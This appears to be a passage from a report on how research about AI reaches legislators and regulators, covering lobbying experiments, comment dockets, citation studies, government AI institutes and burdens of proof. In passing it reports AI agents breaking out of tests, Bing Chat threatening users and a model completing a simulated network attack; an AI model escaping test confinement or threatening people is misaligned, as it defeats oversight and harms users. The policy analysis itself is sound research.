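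Schiff then used statistical models that ask whether one group's attention helps to predict another's. In simplified form:

Congress now = a + b × Congress before + c × public before + error

The term with b accounts for Congress's tendency to keep discussing the same topics. If c is above zero, the public's earlier attention improves the prediction even after allowing for that tendency, and researchers say the public "leads" Congress.

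By this test, the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics. Schiff expected the public to have the most influence on ethics, because ordinary people suffer the consequences of surveillance and faulty automated decisions. Congress produced about as many messages on ethics (413) as on innovation (417), so a shortage of messages cannot easily explain the difference. However, the public posted almost four times as much about innovation as about ethics, which would make its influence on innovation easier to detect.

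Schiff points out that the public's posts can come before those of Congress without causing them. If a company releases an impressive product, the public may post about it on Monday and members of Congress on Thursday, without anyone in Congress having read the public's posts. People who post about AI on Twitter also differ from the public as a whole, and nobody can tell from a congressman's post how he would vote.

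Studies of other subjects and legislatures have reached different conclusions. Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. *Bottom Up?* draws on more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 and describes a mix of national and local influences on state legislators.

The data end three years before ChatGPT. Schiff's scheme treated safety as one of many concerns under ethics, but he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become popular. It is therefore still unclear whether public alarm about losing control of AI leads Congress, and the earlier results for ethics are a reason to doubt that it does.

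### The race with China, 2025 to 2026

The competition frame was the least common of the three in Congress's messages from 2017 to 2019. By 2025 it was dominant, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which compares two Senate hearings. In May 2023 the Judiciary Committee discussed licences, audits and a new regulator for AI. In May 2025 the Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for regulation at the first hearing but said at the second that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

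The comparison probably exaggerates the change. The two committees have different jobs, and the article's author favours light regulation and had recently testified at three hearings on AI. But the White House had moved in the same direction. President Trump had replaced Biden's order on AI with one about American dominance, and his administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

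Cruz had already used this frame in 2016, when he warned about losing the lead to China, as Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* recalls. By 2025 he chaired the full committee, and the president agreed with him. State legislators had shown as much interest in ethics as in competition in 2021, so the competition frame may have prevailed in Washington mainly because its supporters came to control the agenda. This is an inference from two different groups of politicians at different times, and real progress by Chinese companies would also explain some of the change.

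By early 2026 the phrase was routine. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used it in January to support a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals. Andy Barr, another Republican, used it to argue for burning more coal. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, used it to attack the administration for allowing sales of some chips to China, and to promote his own bill restricting the most advanced ones. Brian Mast, a Republican chairman, said a bill requiring some chips to verify their location was about "winning the AI arms race".

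These politicians agreed on the frame but wanted quite different things from the government. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the race is real but that people use it to "unlock" other policies, which should be judged on their own merits. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that his colleagues kept repeating the phrase without a strategy.

Safety researchers may want to frame their proposals in terms of competition with China, and for some proposals this works. Protecting the most capable models from theft helps an American company stay ahead and also keeps a dangerous system away from criminals. The frame works badly for safety measures that take time. A legislator who accepts that winning is the aim will see six months of extra testing as letting China gain six months, so a researcher who uses the frame helps make the case against that testing.

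The frame may also appeal to politicians more than to voters. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37 per cent of Americans called leadership in AI critical. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 80 per cent were concerned about AI and 70 per cent expected it to reduce job opportunities. The pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that voters partly blame data centres for higher energy prices. He thought talk of a race might make data centres more palatable to Republicans, but voters had not accepted a similar argument for paying more because of the war in Iran.

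### The same briefing from a staffer and an advocate

Legislators also judge information by who brings it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between March 2016 and March 2018. One legislature was in the South and had few staff, low pay and short sessions, while the other was in the Northeast, sat all year and paid well. In each experiment, a real lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about measures already moving through the legislature.

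| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Sign of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, South | A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, in person | 81 | Cosponsoring a bill |
| 2, Northeast | A private college's lobbyist, by email | 210 | A supportive tweet |
| 3, Northeast | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | A supportive tweet |
| 4, Northeast | The president of a colleges' association, by email | 196 | A supportive tweet |

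None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In the first three experiments, legislators who received the information supported the measures 1 to 3 percentage points less often than the others, a difference that could have been chance. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted support. Repeating the message did not help. Among legislators who were in both of the college lobbyist's experiments, support was 2.4 per cent for those he never briefed, 3.2 per cent for those he briefed once and 1.2 per cent for those he briefed twice.

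Only the first experiment also tested a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff, who worked for the Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in the subject. He and the advocate had the same information about 16 bills. They were assigned different legislators and offered to brief each one on four of the bills, chosen at random. The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators and the staffer met 25 of his 29, so access does not explain the result. Legislators assigned to the staffer were over 10 points more likely to cosponsor a bill than the control group, partly because two popular bills had, by chance, come up too often in his briefings. After correcting for this, Camp and colleagues put his effect at 4 points.

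The four-point difference is weak evidence because, with 29 legislators and four bills each, it amounts to about five extra cosponsorships. The experiment also had only one staffer and one advocate, so it cannot separate the effect of their jobs from the effect of their personal abilities. The staffer may have been better at explaining bills.

Earlier work in the same legislature gives the finding some support. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) found that legislators were 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing. This was an increase of only about 5 percentage points, because few legislators cosponsored any given bill. A critical briefing reduced support, which suggests that legislators were responding to the content rather than just being polite to the person briefing them.

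In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Zelizer says he worked for the caucus and personally briefed about 75 legislators. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer took part in both experiments, so the staffer who outperformed the advocate appears to have been one of the researchers. This does not invalidate the result, since he chose neither the legislators nor the bills. But he knew the experiment's purpose, so it needs to be repeated with staff who don't know it.

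Camp and colleagues also warn against concluding that lobbying is useless. Their lobbyists arrived late, when the text of the bills was largely settled. A lobbyist may have more influence over which bills exist, or over one committee chair, than over a hundred ordinary members. The setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol.

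For AI safety, the most plausible lesson is that information works better when it comes from someone whom legislators already rely on and who gains nothing from the bill. Rutgers (2024) suggests that the most influential intermediaries may already work in government, including legislators with scientific training whose colleagues ask them for advice. A laboratory might do more by spending a day with one such person than by emailing a hundred offices, though it would then depend on that person to repeat the findings accurately.

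### A trial in Congress

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an American programme, tries to build relationships that last longer than a briefing or an email. It puts congressional offices in touch with researchers who work on the offices' current concerns. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned offices interested in child and family policy to the programme or a control group. Offices in the programme later said they valued research more as a way to understand issues than control offices did, and their bills contained more signs of research use.

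The second measure is much better than a click, because a bill is part of a legislator's real work and does not depend on her memory or politeness. But it does not show that research affected a decision. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills that never become law, and a drafter can mention research to make a bill look respectable, a use of research that Boswell calls substantiating. The programme also combined several kinds of help, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered.

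Child policy also had a large body of research on programmes that people have tried, which AI lacks. An office can get an answer based on trials when it asks what reduces child abuse, but if it asks what prevents a loss of control over AI, it will mostly get expert judgement, and experts may disagree. The child policy trial therefore supports building relationships early, but it offers less reassurance that a relationship will produce a well-supported bill on AI.

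Relationships with legislators also take time to start. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* advises researchers to begin with the legislators most likely to read their emails, who tend to be women, white and newer to the legislature. This saves effort, but following the advice strictly would mean informing the same people repeatedly and neglecting the senior members who chair committees.

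### What advocates say about their own briefings

Groups that brief politicians on AI often publish their results. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful systems, reported that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025. By December more than 100 had backed its campaign. Such accounts include details that experiments miss, such as the questions politicians ask and the explanations that confuse them. They also show that a small organisation can get meetings, but they cannot establish that the briefings changed anyone's mind.

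The college lobbyists received encouraging replies, but a comparison with legislators who had not received their information showed no effect. Several offices thanked the lobbyists for their views, two staffers wrote that their legislators had publicised their support, and one legislator replied, "I am on board". A lobbyist relying on these replies would have described the campaign as a modest success.

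The same could be true of signatures on a statement about AI. Suppose a group briefs 100 legislators and 40 then sign. If 30 of them would have signed anyway after a short email, the briefings produced only 10 signatures. The group could measure this by listing 200 legislators, drawing 100 at random for briefings, and sending the rest only the statement. It would have to count everyone drawn for a briefing, including those who refused a meeting, as Hjort and colleagues did with the Brazilian mayors who stayed away. It cannot learn the briefings' effect by asking the signatories, who may not know whether they would have signed anyway and have reason to be kind about a meeting they enjoyed.

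Advocates have reasons not to do this. They may not want to leave 100 legislators without a briefing when they think the danger is urgent, and a null result could frighten donors. The first objection is weaker when a group has time for only 100 meetings, since some legislators will have to wait anyway and a draw is as fair as any other way of choosing.

Signing also commits a legislator to little. One who signs in May could vote against a bill in November because it would eliminate jobs in her constituency, and the account published in May will not include that vote.

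### Should researchers try to persuade?

Since policymakers often use emotional shortcuts, Cairney advises researchers to tell simple stories that fit what their audience already believes, and to join coalitions of people who want similar things. If a researcher just sends a 60-page report and waits, policymakers will hear simple stories only from her opponents.

*Narratives as tools for influencing policy change* describes the long-standing "knowledge deficit" approach, in which experts assume that people disagree with them because they lack facts and will come to agree once they are taught them. The Danish councillors who misread simple tables when the labels conflicted with their politics are strong evidence against that assumption.

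Critics of persuasion can reject the idea of a knowledge deficit, accept that stories work, and still worry about their side effects. Legislators listen to researchers partly because researchers seem to have no side, and a researcher who campaigns may lose that advantage. The advocate in the Southern legislature had strong relationships there, a personal connection to the subject and the same facts as the staffer, but Camp and colleagues found that he had no measurable effect. They suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible.

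There is some evidence of the same penalty among the public. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a penalty for persuasion in the United States and Britain. Participants named an issue and then imagined hearing about it from a campaign on the other side. In one version, a campaigner only shared information and answered questions, and let them decide what to do with it. Using an AI chatbot instead of a human carried a separate penalty. But these were imagined conversations with political opponents, and a legislator may be more forgiving of a scientist she knows.

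The evidence does not show that telling a story in itself makes people trust a researcher less. In the addiction trials, the stories that helped were the senders' own, and they may have worked by showing why the sender cared. An audience is more likely to lose trust if it later learns that the story was unusual or exaggerated, as Leicht thinks happened with the warnings about AI-designed pathogens.

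Joining a coalition can get a researcher into meetings she would never get alone, and its other members may know which clause of a bill is still open. But the coalition also makes policy demands, and a scientist who has measured how often agents break out of tests may find herself listed in support of a moratorium on data centres. A legislator who wants data centres will then discount her measurements too. Organisations can reduce this risk by having the people who run the tests answer questions from anyone while their allies do the campaigning. This arrangement will fail if legislators see the two groups as one, which they may well do when the same donor funds both.

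Some persuasion is wrong even if nobody notices it. Telling a legislator about one break-in while hiding that there were more than 141,000 runs would give her a false idea of how often break-ins happen, and she makes decisions on other people's behalf based on what she is told. The researcher can avoid this by adding a sentence to the story: "This happened three times in more than 141,000 runs, and the company says it had set up the tests wrongly." That makes the story less frightening, and some legislators will lose interest.

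## Written submissions, citations and government institutes

Officials can ignore emails and briefings, but American federal agencies also run a procedure that requires them to consider what outsiders send. This procedure continues even when Congress and the newspapers are focused on other subjects. Committee documents, expert testimony and the government's own testing institutes also bring evidence to officials during those periods.

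### What an agency owes a commenter

Congress often passes a broad law and leaves the detailed rules to an agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency usually publishes a draft rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, considers the comments and issues a final version. Lawyers call this notice and comment. Most agencies post the draft and the comments online in a public file called a docket.

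Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. A university laboratory writes that nobody can find the cause of an incident that quickly, and suggests a short first report with a fuller one a month later. The agency can accept all or part of the suggestion, or keep its own rule and explain why. If it ignores a significant point, a court may strike the rule down. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* explains that courts used to treat the duty to respond to significant comments as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described it as a requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act.

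The duty applies only when an agency makes a rule. Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask for views before any rule exists, and they don't have to answer the replies.

### Forty dockets on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence people send to agencies about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, which included proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

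The dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicate campaign letters, supplementary attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664.

They used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its work by marking up 101 comments by hand. About 80 per cent of the links and footnotes it extracted were right, counting near matches, and it found slightly more than 80 per cent of those in the comments. These errors matter little if they are equally common for every type of commenter, but they may not be, because a university's reference list could be easier for a model to read than a company's scattered links.

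The comments contained 26,540 citations that the researchers could classify. Websites made up 54 per cent, research articles 20 per cent, government documents 19 per cent and legal sources 6 per cent. The table compares the commenters with businesses, after adjusting for the length of their comments. Its last column shows how much of the research they cited came from their own organisation.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Own research |
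|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | not given |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6% |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 15.6% |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 13.7% |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40.3% |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses, but they cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal arguments.

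Preprints, papers that researchers post online before other experts have reviewed them, made up 41.9 per cent of the research citations. The share ranged from 26 per cent for trade associations to 51 per cent for civil society groups, but after adjustment no type of commenter differed reliably from another. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a reviewed publication, and some of the others were probably too recent to have done so. An agency that waited for peer review would therefore miss much of what people know about AI, but it would avoid relying on some work that reviewers later rejected.

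More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, counting websites as well as research. Fifty-five per cent of these self-citations came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, although Tran and colleagues, who collected the figures, write in their discussion that businesses did so most often. Businesses relied more on preprints, which made up 64 per cent of the research they cited from their own organisation, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The high rate of self-citation by universities is less suspicious than it looks, because a law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as citing her own organisation, even if the two have never met. The measure also leaves out university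 studies that a company paid for and then cited.

### Advocates and brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using a distinction from Roger Pielke, an American political scientist who described the roles experts play in policy disputes. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, while an honest broker widens it by presenting a range of evidence and options. Pielke also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others.

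In the dispute over the 72-hour rule, an issue advocate might send three studies that support keeping it. An honest broker would set out what is known about the options of 24 hours, 72 hours and a month, including the drawbacks of each. If the agency asked how long past investigations took, a science arbiter would answer.

Tran and colleagues call businesses issue advocates because they cite little and rely on their own standing. They compare universities and government bodies to science arbiters because each mostly cites the kind of material it produces. They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every kind.

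The label "honest broker" goes further than the data support. A group that wants a moratorium on AI could cite 30 papers, ten court cases and a government report, all in favour of one, and still look like an honest broker in this study, which did not record what commenters wanted or how they used their sources. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measures as signs of a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence. A better test would be to read 100 of the comments and note whether each one mentions a finding against its own position.

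### Do companies win by supplying the information?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of it called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. AI looks vulnerable to this because developers know most about their own systems. But Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture, since businesses cited less evidence than most other groups.

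The word "alone" makes the claim narrow, and even the narrow claim has some gaps. Wagner's theory is about volume, but the comparison adjusts for length. In the study's model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. A business that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore cite about as many sources. Businesses also sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

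Citations are also a poor measure of what companies know. A developer that describes how its safety filter performed last month has no publication to cite. If it links to a technical report on its own site, the study may count the report as a website rather than research. Yet regulators want this kind of material. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

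The study's largest gap is that it does not cover what happens outside the docket. Companies lobby in private, testify to Congress, speak to journalists and fund academic research. They may also talk to officials before the agency has drafted anything. A company that has already persuaded officials in a meeting can send a short comment with four links. The study therefore makes one route to capture look less likely, but it cannot measure how much capture there is. If capture happens in dockets, Tran and colleagues think the risk comes from the few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves, not from industry in general.

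### An answer is not agreement

A comment cited in a final rule has not necessarily influenced it. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In these rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will survive in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

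The remaining third does not measure influence either, because an agency may have already planned the change, or ten commenters may have asked for it.

Large campaigns get a similar result. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood* that agencies responded to the vast majority of mass comment campaigns, but there was little consistency between what the campaigns wanted and what the rules contained. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for substantive changes. Comments about a rule's legal basis received much more detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. The laboratory in the example would have a better chance of getting "serious incident" defined more clearly than of getting a different deadline.

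Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019) came closer to testing whether comments change the evidence an agency uses. In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, they compared the text of comments on an EPA emissions rule with the research in the agency's impact analyses. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on changes in that research. Businesses cited the least research of any organisations in the AI dockets, but the commenters who send the most research may not be the ones who influence which research an agency uses.

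But power does not always explain who gets a response. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but not more to comments from committee chairs or members of the majority party. Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rules, so Love's warning applies here too.

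Nobody has yet done this work for AI. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare the comments with.

### Two parties, two sets of papers

Citations in Congress have the same ambiguity, but they show who draws on which research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) covers 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 publications from 121 ideological think tanks, from 1995 to 2021. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times more likely to cite science than right-leaning ones.

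Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties. Some of this low overlap is unavoidable, because a paper with one citation cannot have been cited by both. Furnas and colleagues therefore shuffled the citations between the parties at random, keeping each party's total and each paper's total the same. If party made no difference, the overlap would have been 12 to 13 per cent. Among papers with at least two citations in committee documents, the actual overlap was 31 per cent, against an expected 59 per cent.

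Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles to check whether the parties were simply working on different subjects, and the gap remained. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-of-centre think tank cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-of-centre one cited research on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Each think tank may have cited sound work, but they asked different questions, as in the issue bias that Parkhurst describes.

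Trust in scientists also differs by party. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Forty-four per cent of the Democrats and 10 per cent of the Republicans trusted them completely.

Committee documents are an imperfect guide to what politicians read, because most hearing documents consist of transcripts and witnesses' statements. A citation attributed to Congress may come from a professor's statement that no member read. The study also assigned each committee document to the party in control, even if the minority had invited the witness. This mixes the two parties' sources, so the true overlap may be smaller than it appears.

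A few papers do reach both sides. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that, among papers with at least two policy citations, those cited by both sides had far more scientific citations, were older and were less likely to be preprints. Think tank publications that cited these papers received 37 per cent more citations in later policy documents, although this may be because better publications cite better sources and also attract more readers.

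AI safety research is poorly placed to join this group. Much of it is new, it circulates as preprints, and it belongs largely to computer science, where papers reached both sides at only 20 to 25 per cent of the expected rate. In the earlier study, preprints made up only 1 to 3 per cent of the papers that a single party's committees or think tanks cited, compared with 42 per cent of research citations in the AI dockets. That study's data end before ChatGPT, when neither party had much reason to cite research on AI. Even so, a paper that Democratic staff quote may not reach Republicans, so it is safer to send it to both and to include the outcomes that each side cares about.

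### When Congress invites academics

Researchers can also reach decision makers by testifying, and academics seem to have the most opportunity to do so when a subject is new. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, analysed about 61,000 congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Academics appeared at only 21 per cent of the hearings, where they made up 18 per cent of the witnesses.

Dye measured how new an issue was by comparing a short summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One measure counted words that had never appeared before, such as "blockchain" when it first came up in hearings on finance. Another counted how often the summary's words had appeared in the past, and a third used software to estimate how much the summary's meaning differed from that of recent hearings.

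Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when the issue was newer, on all three measures. On the third measure, moving from a fairly familiar hearing to a fairly unfamiliar one raised the predicted share by about six percentage points for the House science committee, which invites many academics. Across all hearings, academics average only about 4 per cent of witnesses, so the same change would add roughly 1.5 points.

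Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern. Dye's explanation is that they avoid subjects Congress may never take up because they depend on donors or politicians who want useful work. Academics win promotion by publishing something original, whether or not a politician needs it. When a subject suddenly reaches Congress, academics may be the only people who have studied it. Others then catch up and present their work in a form that is easier to use.

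If AI follows this pattern, university researchers will lose ground as hearings on it become routine. Dye also warns that academics who chase current debates may give up the advantage that makes them useful. But Dye compared academics only with think tanks and government agencies, not with companies. AI differs in that companies can be the first to know about a new danger, because they have the model before anyone else does. Developers could therefore take the place of academics as witnesses at early hearings.

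### How government institutes package their findings

Government institutes start with an advantage over all these outsiders because officials already expect to hear from them. Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to some models. Its staff give successive models the same tasks, so they can tell a minister that a new model has done something no earlier one could. They then condense the results into a sentence or a few pages, as they did with the Mythos finding and the letter to Burnham.

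Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes evaluations and technical guidance, but it cannot block a model's release.

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and involves no new tests. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads its team of about 100 experts, and some 30 governments and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. The experts describe risks and safeguards without recommending policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same summary. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the experts published two shorter updates that autumn because a yearly review went out of date so quickly.

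The report's direct effect is hard to find. Two weeks after the first edition came out, governments met in Paris for an AI summit. The summit gave more attention to investment than to the risks described in the report, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The report may still have given officials a common vocabulary, which would be a conceptual use.

### Did a finding change a decision?

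The institutes' tests are easier to connect to particular events. The table gives two American and two British examples.

| Finding | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 | OpenAI repaired them, by its own account within one business day | Very little |
| CAISI rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones in September 2025 | The commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance | He already held that view, and parts of his department had reportedly banned DeepSeek from staff devices in March |
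| AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network | British ministers wrote to business leaders and promoted a voluntary pledge | Anthropic was already withholding the model because of its hacking skill |
| AISI's directors warned about AI that helps to build its successors in November 2026 | Burnham announced a Cabinet committee and a plan for an international compact | A suspected AI-assisted cyberattack and talks with AI companies |

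The first case is the clearest, because OpenAI could not have repaired flaws it did not know about. But the decision maker was a company, and the repair was a small burden. Mythos is the best example of a government acting on a test, although the test mainly affected when ministers wrote. The DeepSeek evaluation mostly supported a position the secretary already held. None of the four findings led directly to a binding rule on AI developers.

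The institutes may be influential because they produce numbers. Officials can compare a score across models, follow it over time and quote it to defend a decision. Kendall's letter used a four-month doubling time in this way. Officials can also use numbers to detect a gradual change that no single accident would reveal.

The four cases only partly support this explanation. OpenAI needed to see a working attack rather than a score. The main point about Mythos was that it finished the exercise at all. The November letter contained statistics, but its central message was a judgement, and it came before the most ambitious of the four responses. The doubling time did not change the advice to businesses.

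Access and position probably matter more than numerical scores. AISI could test Mythos while the public could not use it, and its directors could speak to the Prime Minister in the days before they wrote to him. AISI also works inside the government it informs, like the staffer who outperformed an advocate in Camp and colleagues' experiment. Universities send agencies numbers too, but nobody has shown that these have a comparable effect. Four cases cannot settle the question, but an institute could help answer it by giving some officials a result with its score and others the same result in words.

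Wagner's worry about information capture may apply better to the institutes than to public comments, because the institutes need developers' permission to test unreleased models and may rely on the developers' own data, as in the November letter. Even without submitting comments, a developer could influence what a government knows by choosing which models to share and when.

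## How much evidence governments ask for before they act

In 2025 several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The companies added the safeguards because they had not shown that the models were safe, although they had not shown that the models were dangerous either. A legislature that wants evidence of actual harm before it passes a law could read the same results and do nothing, because nobody had suffered any harm. The responses would differ because the companies and the legislature had different burdens of proof. A burden of proof is a rule, stated or not, about who must show what before anyone acts, and it decides the outcome when the evidence is unclear, as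 it often is with AI. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while most other manufacturers can sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a sensible burden of proof depends on. Suppose a government could require outside testing of the most capable models now, or wait five years until researchers have settled whether a suspected danger is real. After five years it would know the answer and could adopt or drop the rule, so only the costs in those five years matter. The rule would cost $10 billion in testing and delayed products. If the danger is real, it would do $200 billion of harm, and the rule would prevent half of that. With p as the probability that the danger is real, the expected costs in billions are:

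cost of acting now = 10 + p × 100

cost of waiting = p × 200

If p is 5 per cent, acting costs 15 and waiting costs 10, so the government should wait. If p is 20 per cent, acting costs 30 and waiting costs 40, so it should act. The two costs are equal when p is 10 per cent, which is the cost of the rule divided by the harm it would prevent. The table shows how this break-even probability moves when one part of the example changes.

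| Change to the example | Act if the danger is at least this likely |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| The danger would do $2 trillion of harm | 1% |
| The rule would cost $30 billion | 30% |
| The rule would prevent only a tenth of the harm | 50% |
| A reporting rule costs $0.5 billion and prevents a twentieth of the harm | 5% |

A government that waits until it is 95 per cent sure of a harm before making a rule is acting as if the rule would do nearly as much damage as the harm it would prevent. That assumption might be reasonable for a ban on advanced AI, but it is hardly reasonable for a reporting requirement.

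More evidence about the danger helps only if it could move an official's estimate across the break-even point. Two officials who put the danger at 3 and 40 per cent disagree about the original testing rule, but both would support it if the possible harm were $2 trillion. Evidence about how well the rule works can matter just as much. In the table, learning that it works badly raises the break-even point from 10 to 50 per cent, so researchers who study only the danger leave a large part of the calculation to guesswork.

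The choice between waiting and acting also depends on whether a mistake could be reversed. Waiting is worse than the example suggests if the harm would be permanent, and so is acting if nobody could repeal the rule after a false alarm.

Some people distrust this calculation because anyone can lower the break-even point by describing a larger disaster. If the disaster would do $20 trillion of harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would justify the testing rule, and no official can check either number.

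### The case for a high standard

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against several people who want strong evidence before governments adopt new rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimating p, the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, is meaningless because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

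Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. For example, if a search engine gives a criminal the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot imposes a large burden but prevents little harm.

In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. They thought it overemphasized hypothetical risks and could hurt American competitiveness. They accepted that the risks might justify precaution in principle, but said current evidence suggested otherwise.

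Governments have practical reasons to be wary of early rules. Once an agency has hired staff to enforce a rule and companies have paid to comply with it, both have reasons to keep it. Bengio and colleagues, who are not hostile to regulation, warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Forecasts of harm can also prove wrong or premature, as the warnings about AI-designed pathogens did in Leicht's account.

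Rules can also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Competition from China increases the downside of an American rule and reduces its benefit, because a rule that slows American developers does not stop a Chinese developer from releasing an equally dangerous model.

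While governments wait for more evidence, courts can still apply existing rules on fraud, negligence and hacking to AI companies. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how little this can fix. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread by itself and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him under a 1986 law, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained.

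The case for a high standard of evidence is strongest when a rule is expensive, hard to repeal, and aimed at a danger nobody can estimate. It is much weaker when a rule is cheap and its main purpose is to find out how large the danger is.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their reply on that second kind of rule. They agree that governments need evidence, but object that if governments insist on it before they act, this can stop anyone from collecting it, because developers hold much of it and can keep it to themselves. In 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the technical and management choices that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from those choices.

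They also argue that the available evidence favours some conclusions over others. Researchers can easily measure whether a model insults a group of people, but not the subtler associations it makes with that group. A record of success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less inclined to listen to safety warnings.

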